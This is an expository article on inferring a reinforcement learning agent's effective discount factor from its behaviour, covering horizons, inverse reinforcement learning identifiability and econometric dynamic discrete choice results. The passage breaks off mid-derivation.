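# Estimating a reinforcement learning agent's effective discount factor from its trajectories

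## What a discount factor is and what it means to estimate one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An action that earns a large reward now can reduce later rewards by an even larger amount, so the training algorithm needs a rule for comparing early rewards with late ones. The usual rule is to multiply a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its size, one two steps away for 81 per cent, and one ten steps away for about 35 per cent.

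Engineers choose the discount factor γ before training starts, but the trained agent may behave as if it had a different one. To estimate this effective discount factor, an analyst looks for the value that best accounts for a record of what the agent did. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to a long history in economics and psychology of inferring from people's choices how they discount the future.

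### States, policies and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything in the past that would help predict what comes next. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose state is just its current camera image. The same image can occur at different velocities and lead to different next states, so the image alone is not an adequate state.

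Arora and Doshi (2018) include γ in their definition of an MDP in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, while Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi leave it out in *What is your discount factor?* because it is the unknown they want to find. Leaving it out suits estimation because the task stays fixed while γ varies.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities of acting if the rule involves chance. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards, and a trajectory that comes to an end is an episode. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

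G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Since chance usually plays some part, an agent can only compare expected returns. A value function supplies them. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The two satisfy a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ],

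where r is the immediate reward and s′ the next state. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q.

The discount factor γ affects an optimal agent's behaviour only by changing which action has the highest value in a state. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 may change every action's value, but if the same action remains best in every state, the agent behaves the same way, and we can't tell from its actions which γ it used.

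### From γ to steps and seconds

Raw values of γ are hard to interpret, particularly near 1, so it helps to convert them to a horizon or a half-life. The agent's horizon is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ², …, which equals 1/(1−γ). It is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half. Solving γᵗ = 1/2 gives t = ln 2/(−ln γ).

| γ | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ) |
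|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps |

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by less than one per cent but multiplies the horizon by ten. An error of ±0.005 therefore has little effect on the horizon around 0.9 and a large effect around 0.99, which is a good reason to report the estimate as a horizon in steps.

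Rewards beyond the horizon still carry weight. At γ = 0.99, about 37 per cent of the total weight lies more than 100 steps away. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that contain all but a share ε of the weight. For geometric discounting, this is log ε/log γ, rounded up, which gives 299 steps when ε is 5 per cent and γ is 0.99. The same discount factor can therefore give a horizon of 69, 100 or 299 steps, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret its published horizon.

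Comparing systems also requires converting steps to seconds. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2, had a half-life of 46 seconds at γ = 0.998 and five minutes at γ = 0.9997. These figures match the game's timing. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the networks observed every fourth frame, so one step lasts 0.133 seconds. A half-life of 346 steps is then 46 seconds, and one of 2,310 steps is a little over five minutes. If the networks had observed every frame, the same γ would have given a half-life a quarter as long.

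### A choice between 1 now and 2 later

The following example is invented for illustration. An agent in a starting state has two actions. It can take a reward of 1 immediately, which ends the episode, or it can wait, in which case it has nothing further to decide and receives a reward of 2 after d steps. Taking is worth 1. Waiting is worth 2γᵈ. An optimal agent therefore waits exactly when

2γᵈ > 1, that is, when γ > 2^(−1/d).

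If the delay is ten steps, the threshold is 2^(−1/10), or about 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.9 values waiting at 2 × 0.349 = 0.70 and takes the reward of 1, while an agent with γ = 0.95 values waiting at 2 × 0.599 = 1.20 and waits. The threshold is an indifference point, a discount factor at which two policies are equally good and the best policy changes. Because the later reward is twice the earlier one, the agent waits when its half-life is longer than the delay. The agents in the table above would wait at most 6, 68 and 692 steps.

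In the same example, suppose an analyst who knows the rewards but not γ sees the agent wait ten steps. This rules out every γ below 0.933 but leaves every γ above it, which means the horizon could be anything from about 15 steps to infinity. The observation does not favour 0.95 over 0.9999, and recording the same choice a thousand more times would not narrow the interval of possible values.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues open their paper with a similar choice, between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 1 at every step starting with the next. The stream of rewards is worth γ/(1−γ), so it is the better option when γ is above 1/2.

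### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The training discount is the discount factor γ used by the algorithm that trained the agent. In Q-learning, a common algorithm, each update moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus γ times the highest estimated value in the next state. This γ sometimes reflects the designer's view of how much the future should count, but Schultheis and colleagues list other reasons for discounting: it keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite, and it can represent the chance that the process stops. The choice of γ can also affect stability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where the default is 0.99, larger values helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) studied how a γ below the task's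 own can improve performance when data are scarce, by acting like a penalty on overly complicated solutions. A designer may therefore choose a lower training discount even when they want far-sighted behaviour.

The effective discount factor is the one that best describes the trained agent's choices, given a stated reward and a stated model of how choices follow from values. It need not exist inside the agent, because γ was a constant in the training code and the trained agent is often just a network that maps states to actions. In the example above, even the hand-written rule "always wait" has an effective discount factor (any value over 0.933), although no discounting was used to produce it.

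An estimate of γ depends on the stated reward as much as on the data. Suppose the analyst believes the delayed reward is 3 when it is really 2. The threshold for waiting ten steps then falls from 0.933 to 3^(−1/10), about 0.896, so the same behaviour supports a different conclusion about γ.

A single γ can also be the wrong way to describe how an agent discounts. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, review evidence that people and animals often discount hyperbolically, with weight 1/(1 + kt) on a reward t steps away, and they built agents that do the same. An agent with k = 0.05, again an invented value, is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 20 steps, which implies γ = 0.966. It is also indifferent between 1 now and 3 after 40 steps, which implies γ = 0.973, so no exponential discounter matches both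 preferences.

The last thing that can be mistaken for discounting is the chance that the episode ends. Fedus and colleagues explain that discounting by γ in a safe environment gives every action the same value as not discounting in an environment where the agent has a probability 1−γ of dying at each step. An agent that hurries may therefore be impatient, or it may be correctly accounting for the chance that the episode ends.

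If the episode continues with probability c at each step and the agent discounts by γ, the two factors multiply, and a reward t steps away has weight (cγ)ᵗ. Suppose that in the earlier example, each step of the ten-step delay carries a 1 per cent risk that the episode ends with nothing. An agent with γ = 0.94 now takes the immediate reward of 1, because 0.99 × 0.94 is about 0.931, just below the threshold of 0.933. An analyst who overlooked the risk would wrongly conclude that γ is below 0.933. Putting known termination risks into the transition probabilities avoids this error, because γ then accounts only for the discounting that remains.

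### Why anyone would want the estimate

The most direct use of an estimated discount factor is to predict behaviour. When the environment changes, a copy of the agent's past behaviour predicts poorly, but a description of its trade-offs can still apply. Structural econometrics relies on this idea when it infers people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of Danish car ownership whose builders estimated consumers' preferences under one of the world's highest car taxes, then computed the effects of other tax rates, for which there was little historical evidence. In the running example, an analyst who has narrowed γ to between 0.95 and 0.96 can predict that the agent will wait 13 steps but not 17, without having seen it face either delay. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues give a strategic example,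 a small two-player game in which a far-sighted player's best move depends on whether its opponent is short-sighted or far-sighted.

A second use arises in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given the MDP without its reward. A typical procedure starts with a candidate reward, solves for the optimal policy under it, compares that policy with the recorded behaviour, and revises the candidate. Solving for a policy requires a discount factor, and many existing algorithms assume that the true one is known, according to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023).

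If the assumed discount factor is wrong, the inferred reward will be wrong too. Suppose the agent waits ten steps for a reward worth twice the immediate one. An analyst who doesn't know the size of the delayed reward and sets γ at 0.9 would infer that it is worth at least 2.87 times the immediate one. With γ at 0.99, the inferred minimum would be 1.11 times. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) posed the problem as estimating both the reward function and the agent's discount factor.

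Xu and colleagues use "effective discount factor" differently, to mean the value an analyst uses in the inference algorithm. They show that a value smaller than the agent's own discount factor can work better when there are few demonstrations. "Fitting discount" is a clearer name for this value because it doesn't describe the agent.

People also want to know whether a trained system pursues near or distant outcomes, because this affects how it will behave. OpenAI judged this informally for its Dota agent. The networks gave up gold they could have collected at once in order to group together and attack towers, and OpenAI took this as support for its belief that the system optimised over a long horizon. If the gold and the towers carried roughly the rewards one would suppose, this behaviour rules out a very short-sighted agent, but it cannot distinguish a half-life of one minute from a half-life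 of five. The training discount does not settle the question either. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives it as 1 − 1/6300, a horizon of about 14 minutes of play, but the training procedure propagated its corrections back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Whether the finished agent plans 14 minutes ahead therefore has to be tested on the agent itself.

### What an analyst has to settle first

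How to estimate γ depends on whether the reward function is known. Someone who trained the agent usually knows it, and the task is then to find every γ for which the observed policy is optimal, a problem Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues solve. When the reward is unknown, as when the agent is an animal, a person or another firm's system, many combinations of reward and discount factor can explain the same behaviour, so the analyst needs further assumptions to get a meaningful estimate of γ.

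The estimate also depends heavily on whether the policy is deterministic or noisy. Every MDP of the kind described here has a deterministic optimal policy, yet recorded behaviour nearly always looks random to some degree. Rawat and Rust describe two explanations. Econometricians suppose that the agent sees something the analyst does not, so a deterministic choice looks random to the analyst. In machine learning the randomness is often deliberate, and some algorithms add a bonus for unpredictability to the reward so that the agent keeps exploring. Under a deterministic model, one contrary choice is enough to exclude a discount factor, so a single mistake by the agent can exclude the true one. A noisy model allows for mistakes and also uses more of the information in the data, since it can distinguish an agent that waits 95 times in 100 from one that waits 55 times, but it requires an assumption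 about how the noise works.

Finally, the precision of the estimate depends on whether the analyst can vary the environment. In the running example, each delay gives one threshold. If the agent waits 10 steps but refuses to wait 50, its discount factor lies between 0.933 and 0.986, which is a horizon of between 15 and 73 steps. A trial at 25 steps would narrow the range further. An analyst limited to old recordings can do this only if they happen to contain such choices, and they may not. Fedus and colleagues point out that when a single path is best in both the short term and the long term, every way of discounting leads to the same optimal policy.

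## What behaviour reveals about the discount factor when the reward is unknown

An analyst who knows the reward can exclude some discount factors. In the ten-step example, seeing the agent wait ruled out every γ below 0.933. If the reward is unknown, behaviour in a single environment can't exclude any discount factor, because for each one some reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal. The analyst must assume something about the reward to learn anything about γ from that behaviour. The proof is short and helps explain the assumptions that restore information about γ, which all work by disallowing some of the rewards it constructs.

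### Soft-optimal policies

The argument is cleanest for a soft-optimal policy, which chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. Training with a bonus for unpredictability produces such a policy. The bonus at each step is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities multiplied by a number λ, the temperature. Three equations describe the resulting agent:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

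V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

Here E averages over the states s′ that may follow action a in state s, and V includes the bonus. A high temperature makes the choices nearly random, while a temperature close to zero makes the agent pick the best action almost every time. Taking the logarithm of the third equation and substituting the first gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

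With enough data, an analyst can measure how often the agent takes each action in each state, which gives the left-hand side if λ is known. The same data give the transition probabilities that define E. The reward r, the value function V and the discount factor γ remain unknown.

### One policy fits every discount factor

Fix the observed policy π. Choose any discount factor γ′ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and any function V′ of the state. Now define a new reward:

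r′(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V′(s) − γ′E[V′(s′)].

The claim is that π is soft-optimal for the reward r′ and the discount factor γ′. To check it, suppose first that V′ really is the value function of an agent with this reward and discount factor. Then

Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + γ′E[V′(s′)] = λ log π(a|s) + V′(s),

because the two terms in γ′ cancel. Putting this into the formula for V gives V′(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and the result is V′(s), as supposed.

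No other function passes the same test. Suppose a function W did, and let D be the largest gap between W and V′ in any state. Replacing V′ by W changes each Q′ by at most γ′D, and the output of the formula for V changes by no more than the largest change in the Qs. So D ≤ γ′D. Since γ′ is below 1, D must be 0. V′ is therefore the agent's value function, and its policy is exp((Q′ − V′)/λ), which equals π.

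*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved this result and also showed that no other rewards produce π at the chosen discount factor. The rewards of this form make up the feasible reward set, with one member for each choice of V′. The paper studied the reward and treated γ as known, but the theorem holds for every γ in [0, 1). The identified set, meaning all the discount factors that remain consistent with the data and the assumptions however much data there is, is therefore the whole interval.

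When V′ = 0, the reward is λ log π(a|s). This reward does not depend on γ′, so it produces the same policy at every discount factor.

Someone might object that a reward built from the agent's own action frequencies is contrived, and that a preference for simple rewards would exclude it. Simple rewards can leave the same ambiguity, however. Suppose, again as an invented case, that the agent choosing between 1 now and 2 after ten steps is soft-optimal with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. Waiting is worth 1.20, so the agent waits in about 60 per cent of episodes. An analyst who knows everything except γ and the size of the later reward can reproduce that figure in many ways, including these:

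| γ | Later reward | Waits 10 steps | Would wait 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.15 | 60% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 60% | 54% |

All three rewards are equally simple, and the three explanations predict exactly the same behaviour at the delay the analyst observed. Their predictions differ at a delay of 20 steps, where a wrong γ would do harm. Observing the agent at that delay would distinguish the explanations, provided that the later reward stays the same size when the delay changes.

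With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. As Cao and colleagues point out, that leaves n free numbers, which are the values of V′. The discount factor is also unknown, so an analyst needs at least n + 1 further restrictions to determine both the reward and γ.

### Deterministic policies

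A deterministic policy leaves even more room. Xu and colleagues described the rewards that make such a policy optimal, extending a result that Metelli and co-authors had obtained for a fixed discount factor. A reward is feasible at γ′ exactly when it has the form

r′(s, a) = V′(s) − γ′E[V′(s′)] − ζ(s, a),

where V′ is any function of the state, and ζ is zero for the actions the agent takes and zero or positive for the others. The terms cancel as before and leave Q′(s, a) = V′(s) − ζ(s, a). The agent's own action is worth V′(s) and no alternative is worth more, so the policy is optimal.

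The penalty −ζ takes the place of λ log π(a|s) in the soft-optimal formula. If an agent sometimes takes its second-best action, the analyst can infer from the frequency how much worse that action is, but if the agent never takes it, the analyst learns only that it is no better than the action taken. A reward of 0 for the action the agent takes in each state and −1 for every other action therefore makes any deterministic policy optimal at any discount factor.

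### The same problem in economics

Economists reached this result earlier, while studying how people and firms make repeated decisions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, weighing each option's current payoff against its effect on later payoffs. Economists commonly assume that the random part of each payoff, which only the agent sees, follows a type-1 extreme value distribution. The choice probabilities then have the same exponential form as a soft-optimal policy with λ = 1, so all the equations above carry over.

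Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, trace the negative result to work by Rust in 1994 and by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. They explain that choices show only the total difference in value between two options, which is the difference in current payoffs plus the discounted difference in future value. Both parts depend on the same state, so a change in current payoffs can offset any change that a different γ makes to the discounted part.

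Economists usually begin by fixing the payoff of one reference option at zero in every state, which in the construction above means requiring r′ = 0 for one action. This determines V′ once γ′ is chosen, but it does not determine γ′, so it supplies only n of the n + 1 missing restrictions. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give this version of Magnac and Thesmar's result: for any data and any discount factor, exactly one set of payoffs for the remaining options fits. If the reference payoff is not really zero, the fitted model mispredicts what happens when the transition probabilities change, as Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn.

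Most applied researchers assume a value for the discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that this value is usually between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate the discount factor often find lower values.

The assumed distribution of the random part matters too. Abbring and Daljord cite a result by Norets and Tang that if the analyst leaves this distribution almost unrestricted, every discount factor again fits the behaviour, even when the payoffs have a known parametric form. For a trained agent, the corresponding assumption is the soft-optimal model of choice. Knowing that the agent was trained with an entropy bonus gives some grounds for this assumption, but it needs a separate defence if the agent's origin is unknown.

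### Equal immediate rewards with different futures

The most natural way to learn about γ is to find two situations that offer the same immediate reward but lead to different futures. If the agent behaves differently in the two, the difference must be due to the future, and its size should indicate how much the future counts. Economists call the assumption that the immediate rewards are equal an exclusion restriction, because it excludes some feature of the situation from the immediate reward.

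Abbring and Daljord take an example from research on Medicare Part D, the American prescription-drug insurance programme. Patients in the data paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their yearly spending was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A prescription presumably does a patient the same good, at the same price, whether earlier spending was $1,000 or $2,400. But at $2,400, filling it moves the patient closer to paying the full price. A patient who ignores the future changes behaviour only after crossing the threshold, whereas one who looks ahead cuts back before reaching it.

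An analyst studying an artificial agent in a game might be confident that every coin on the map is worth the same to the agent, even though some lie beside an exit and others at a dead end.

It is tempting to conclude that such a comparison gives a single value of γ, and Abbring and Daljord show that it need not. With the reference payoff fixed at zero, their condition has the form

difference in log odds = γ × D(γ).

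The left-hand side compares how strongly the agent favours an option over the reference option in the two situations. D(γ) measures how much more that choice changes the value of the next state in one situation than in the other. It depends on γ because this value already includes discounted rewards from later states. A low γ with a large D(γ) can therefore give the same product as a high γ with a small D(γ).

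The paper's numerical example has three states and two options. The agent picks the first option 50 per cent of the time in one state and 49 per cent of the time in another, a difference in log odds of 0.04. Two discount factors fit these data: 0.34, with a horizon of about 1.5 steps, and 0.95, with a horizon of 20 steps. D is about 0.118 at the first and about 0.042 at the second, so multiplying the discount factor by D gives about 0.04 in both cases.

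Magnac and Thesmar proposed a different restriction, under which the corresponding condition is linear in γ and has at most one solution, which is 0.31 for the same data. But their restriction equates two quantities that already include future values, and Abbring and Daljord argue that it is hard to find real situations where this can be defended. A restriction on immediate rewards is easier to justify, though it may allow a second solution for γ.

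Abbring and Daljord prove that the discount factors consistent with the data are isolated points, and that only finitely many lie below any bound less than 1. This holds as long as the data contain either a difference in behaviour or a difference in the future that a short-sighted agent could respond to. Later work by Hao and colleagues implies that there are at most n − 1 such discount factors when there are n states. The example with three states and two solutions reaches that maximum.

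The structure of the environment can further reduce the number of discount factors that fit the behaviour. If choosing the reference option for ρ steps in a row erases the effect of the earlier choice on the state, at most ρ discount factors fit. In Rust's model of a manager who decides when to replace bus engines, a replacement resets the mileage to zero, so ρ is 1 and a valid restriction would give a single γ. Abbring and Daljord doubt that the restriction holds there, since it requires a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages.

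Deadlines help in a similar way. At the last step of an episode, the agent's choices reflect only differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, the agent faces the same rewards plus one step of future, and any change in its behaviour comes from γ. If the rewards don't change over time and the analyst knows the reference action's reward, comparing the last two steps gives a single γ. This works only if the agent can observe how much time is left. Otherwise, it will behave the same way at both steps whatever its discount factor.

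A restriction can also be testable. An unrestricted reward can fit any behaviour, but an exclusion restriction may leave the equation with no discount factor that solves it, in which case some assumption must be false. The test can miss errors, because the equation may still have a solution under a false restriction, and nothing in the data then shows that the resulting γ is wrong.

Even with a correct restriction on the reward, some behaviour does not reveal the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord describe firms that decide each period whether to serve a market. If entering and leaving cost nothing, a firm can maximise each period's profit separately, so it makes the same decisions at every discount factor. The same is true of an agent whose actions have no lasting effects.

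### Restrictions on the shape of the reward

An analyst who cannot name two situations with equal rewards may still know how rewards vary. For example, a cost may be proportional to a price, or the effect of one variable on the reward may not depend on another. Hao and colleagues study what such knowledge reveals about the discount factor. Each such restriction is a linear equation in the unknown rewards. The model expresses the rewards in terms of γ, so substituting them into the equation leaves a polynomial in γ alone. A valid discount factor must be a root of every such polynomial. Provided that the polynomials are not zero everywhere, at most n − 1 roots can again lie in the permitted range, and several restrictions together often leave only one.

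Weaker knowledge of the reward can still narrow γ to one or more intervals. For example, an analyst may be sure that more profitable market conditions never lower the payoff from planting a crop, without knowing how much they raise it. Inequalities like this rule out some values of γ. In a simulated model of firms entering a market, where the true discount factor was 0.95, inequality restrictions narrowed γ to between 0.939 and 0.972, which corresponds to a horizon of 16 to 36 steps.

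Hao and colleagues also applied the method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For one group of fields, where corn followed corn about 40 per cent of the time, the interval for the discount factor was 0.681 to 0.848, entirely below the values economists usually assume. This result depends on the model of choice and on a statistical division of the fields into types, so it is better evidence that the usual assumption can be wrong than that these farmers look exactly three to seven steps ahead.

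An analyst can sometimes determine γ without determining the reward. In one simulation, firms pay a fixed cost to operate and a further cost to enter, and receive a scrap value when they leave. The analyst knows the operating profit but cannot separate these three amounts. Even so, assuming that none of them varies with the profit conditions gives polynomials in γ that all cross zero at the true value of 0.95. Estimating only the horizon may therefore require fewer assumptions than recovering the full reward function.

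Many IRL methods make the stronger assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of features the analyst has chosen, such as distance travelled or fuel used. A few weights then determine the reward in every state, leaving many restrictions that can be used to estimate γ. Aguirregabiria and colleagues report a result by Komarova and co-authors that this form gives a single discount factor in all but exceptional cases. That precision depends on the chosen features. If they omit something the agent cares about, the fitted γ may shift to compensate, and the analyst would still get a single, precise-looking value.

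### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another common restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not the action. Ng and Russell used it in one of the first IRL methods, published in 2000. By a simple count of equations and unknowns, this restriction should be enough to determine γ. Each state-action pair gives one equation, for a total of nk. The 2n + 1 unknowns are n rewards, n values and γ. With three actions and more than one state, there are at least as many equations as unknowns.

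The count is misleading, as a short derivation made for this explanation shows. Let r(s), γ and V be the agent's true reward, discount factor and value function, with γ above 0. In the general construction, choose V′ = (γ/γ′)V for any γ′ between 0 and 1. Then γ′E[V′(s′)] equals γE[V(s′)], and the new reward simplifies to

r′(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1)V(s).

This reward also depends only on the state, and it gives the same policy at γ′. The restriction excludes only γ′ = 0, because a wholly short-sighted agent with such a reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The counting argument fails because the comparison between actions depends on γ and V only through their product. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the comparison unchanged, and the unknown reward r(s) can be adjusted to match the change in V.

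In a hypothetical world with two rooms, the agent chooses at every step which room to be in next, and room B gives a reward larger by G than room A. Because both rooms offer the same choices, being in B is worth G more than being in A. The log odds of choosing B are therefore γG/λ, so an agent with γ = 0.9 and G = 1 behaves exactly like an agent with γ = 0.45 and G = 2.

By the same derivation, the analyst can determine γ by also knowing that two states give equal rewards. Suppose the actions vary enough in where they lead for the policy to determine γV up to a constant. The same equations then determine r − V up to a constant. Between the two states, γV differs by γ times the difference in V, and r − V differs by minus the difference in V. If the two states differ in value, dividing the first difference by the second and reversing the sign gives γ. This result is cleaner than the one for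 rewards that may depend on the action, but it relies heavily on the assumption that actions carry no costs or benefits of their own.

### Two agents with known discount factors

In Cao and colleagues' theorem, the analyst recovers a reward from behaviour under two distinct discount factors, both already known. The theorem is therefore not a method of estimating γ, though the paper's abstract could be read that way.

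Suppose two soft-optimal agents have the same reward and temperature but different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. Writing the basic equation for each agent and subtracting removes the reward:

λ log(π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s)) = γ₁E[V₁(s′)] − γ₂E[V₂(s′)] − V₁(s) + V₂(s).

The left-hand side is known from the policies, so when γ₁ and γ₂ are given, there are nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values. If these equations determine either value function up to a constant, the feasible-reward formula gives the reward up to an additive constant, which does not affect the agent's choices. If the discount factors are also unknown, the equations are not linear and the theorem does not apply.

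Distinct discount factors are not always enough, so Cao and colleagues also require the two decision problems to be "value-distinguishing", which rules out non-constant value functions with exactly offsetting effects. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets this condition as the absence of non-trivial reward-shaping adjustments that would make the two agents' rewards coincide. The condition fails, for example, when actions do not affect the next state. Both agents then choose by immediate reward alone and behave identically despite their different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines two experts in the same environment and likewise takes their discount factors as given.

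Cao and colleagues note that even when the condition holds, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the reward if the equations are nearly redundant. Discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99 in the same environment would tend to cause this, because the two agents' policies would be hard to tell apart. The theorem also requires the agents' effective discount factors, so using their training discounts as γ₁ and γ₂ will give the wrong reward if these differ from the effective ones.

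The table shows what remains undetermined under each assumption when the analyst knows the transition probabilities, the policy and the temperature exactly. Every row except the last concerns a single soft-optimal agent. "Reference action" means the analyst knows one action's reward in every state.

| What the analyst assumes about the reward | Discount factors that still fit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
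| Nothing | All from 0 up to 1 | Cao and colleagues, applied at each γ |
| Reference action | All from 0 up to 1, each with one reward function | Magnac and Thesmar, as restated by Abbring and Daljord |
| Reference action, and equal rewards in two situations with different futures | Isolated values, at most n − 1 | Abbring and Daljord; Hao and colleagues |
| The same, where ρ reference actions erase the earlier choice | At most ρ values | Abbring and Daljord |
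| Reference action, and rewards that stay the same over an episode's last two steps | One value | Abbring and Daljord |
| Reference action, and equations for the reward's shape | At most n − 1 values, often one | Hao and colleagues |
| Reference action, and inequalities for the reward's shape | One or more intervals | Hao and colleagues |
| Weighted sum of known features | One value, with rare exceptions | Komarova and co-authors, as reported by Aguirregabiria and colleagues |
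| Depends only on the state | All strictly between 0 and 1 | Derivation above |
| Depends only on the state, and two states of different value have equal rewards | One value, if actions vary enough in where they lead | Derivation above |
| Same reward for two agents with known, distinct discount factors | Not estimated; the result is the reward, up to a constant | Cao and colleagues |

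## Finding the discount factors that fit a policy when the reward is known

An analyst who knows the reward and the transition probabilities can compute exactly which discount factors make an observed deterministic policy optimal. In the choice between a reward of 1 now and 2 later, this took one line of algebra because the agent made only one decision. With many states, the value of each decision depends on later ones, but the discount factors still form a finite set of intervals, and the analyst can find their endpoints by solving polynomial equations.

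### How the optimal policy changes with the discount factor

*Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (Smallwood, 1966) studies how the optimal policy depends on γ in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. As Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues restate Smallwood's theorem, the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout it, and the policies of neighbouring intervals differ in a single state. The boundaries between intervals are indifference points, where the policies on either side are equally good.

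The number of intervals is finite because each state's value under a fixed policy π is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. This follows from the linear equations that the values v solve, v = q_π + γP_π v, where q_π lists the expected immediate reward in each state and P_π is the matrix of transition probabilities. The difference between two policies' values in a state is therefore also a ratio of two polynomials, so it is zero either at every γ or at only finitely many. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, use this fact to show that beyond some discount factor below 1, the set of optimal policies no longer changes.

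The claim about a single state needs care because two states can switch actions at the same γ. Feinberg and He (2026) note in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that a policy is optimal at any given γ exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state. So if two states switch at the same γ, a policy that changes the action in only one of them is also optimal there. Under Smallwood's theorem, this policy is a neighbour whose interval has shrunk to a single point.

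*Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) computes all the intervals for a textbook taxi-driver problem with three states and two actions in each. Action 1 always pays more immediately, while action 2 makes the driver more likely to be in state 2 next, where fares are highest.

| Discount factor | Horizon | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
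|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.14 | 1 to 1.2 steps | Action 1 | Action 1 | Action 1 |
| 0.14 to 0.52 | 1.2 to 2.1 steps | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1 |
| 0.52 to 0.79 | 2.1 to 4.7 steps | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 2 |
| 0.79 to 1 | over 4.7 steps | Action 2 | Action 2 | Action 2 |

Choosing action 2 lowers the driver's immediate reward by 1 in state 2, by 3 in state 3 and by 5.25 in state 1. In this problem, as the discount factor rises, the optimal action switches to action 2 first in the state where the loss is smallest and last where it is largest. A driver who picks action 2 everywhere except in state 1 must have a discount factor between 0.52 and 0.79.

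### Testing a single discount factor

To check whether a policy π is optimal at a given γ, the analyst first computes its values, v = (I−γP_π)^(−1)q_π, where I is the identity matrix. For each action a, let q_a list its expected immediate reward in every state, and let P_a be its transition matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(I−γP_a)(I−γP_π)^(−1)q_π ≥ q_a.

The inequality must hold in every state. Replacing the second and third factors by v and rearranging gives v ≥ q_a + γP_a v. This means that taking action a once and then returning to the policy is never better than following the policy from the start.

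The analyst needs to check only single departures from the policy. Suppose the inequality holds for every action, and let ξ be any other policy. Then v ≥ q_ξ + γP_ξ v, because each row is one of the inequalities already checked. Substituting the right-hand side for the v inside it adds another step of ξ's rewards and multiplies the leftover term by another γ. With repeated substitution, the leftover term goes to zero, so v is at least the value of ξ.

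For one state s and one action a, the test reads

[q_π(s) − q_a(s)] + γ[P_π(s) − P_a(s)]v ≥ 0,

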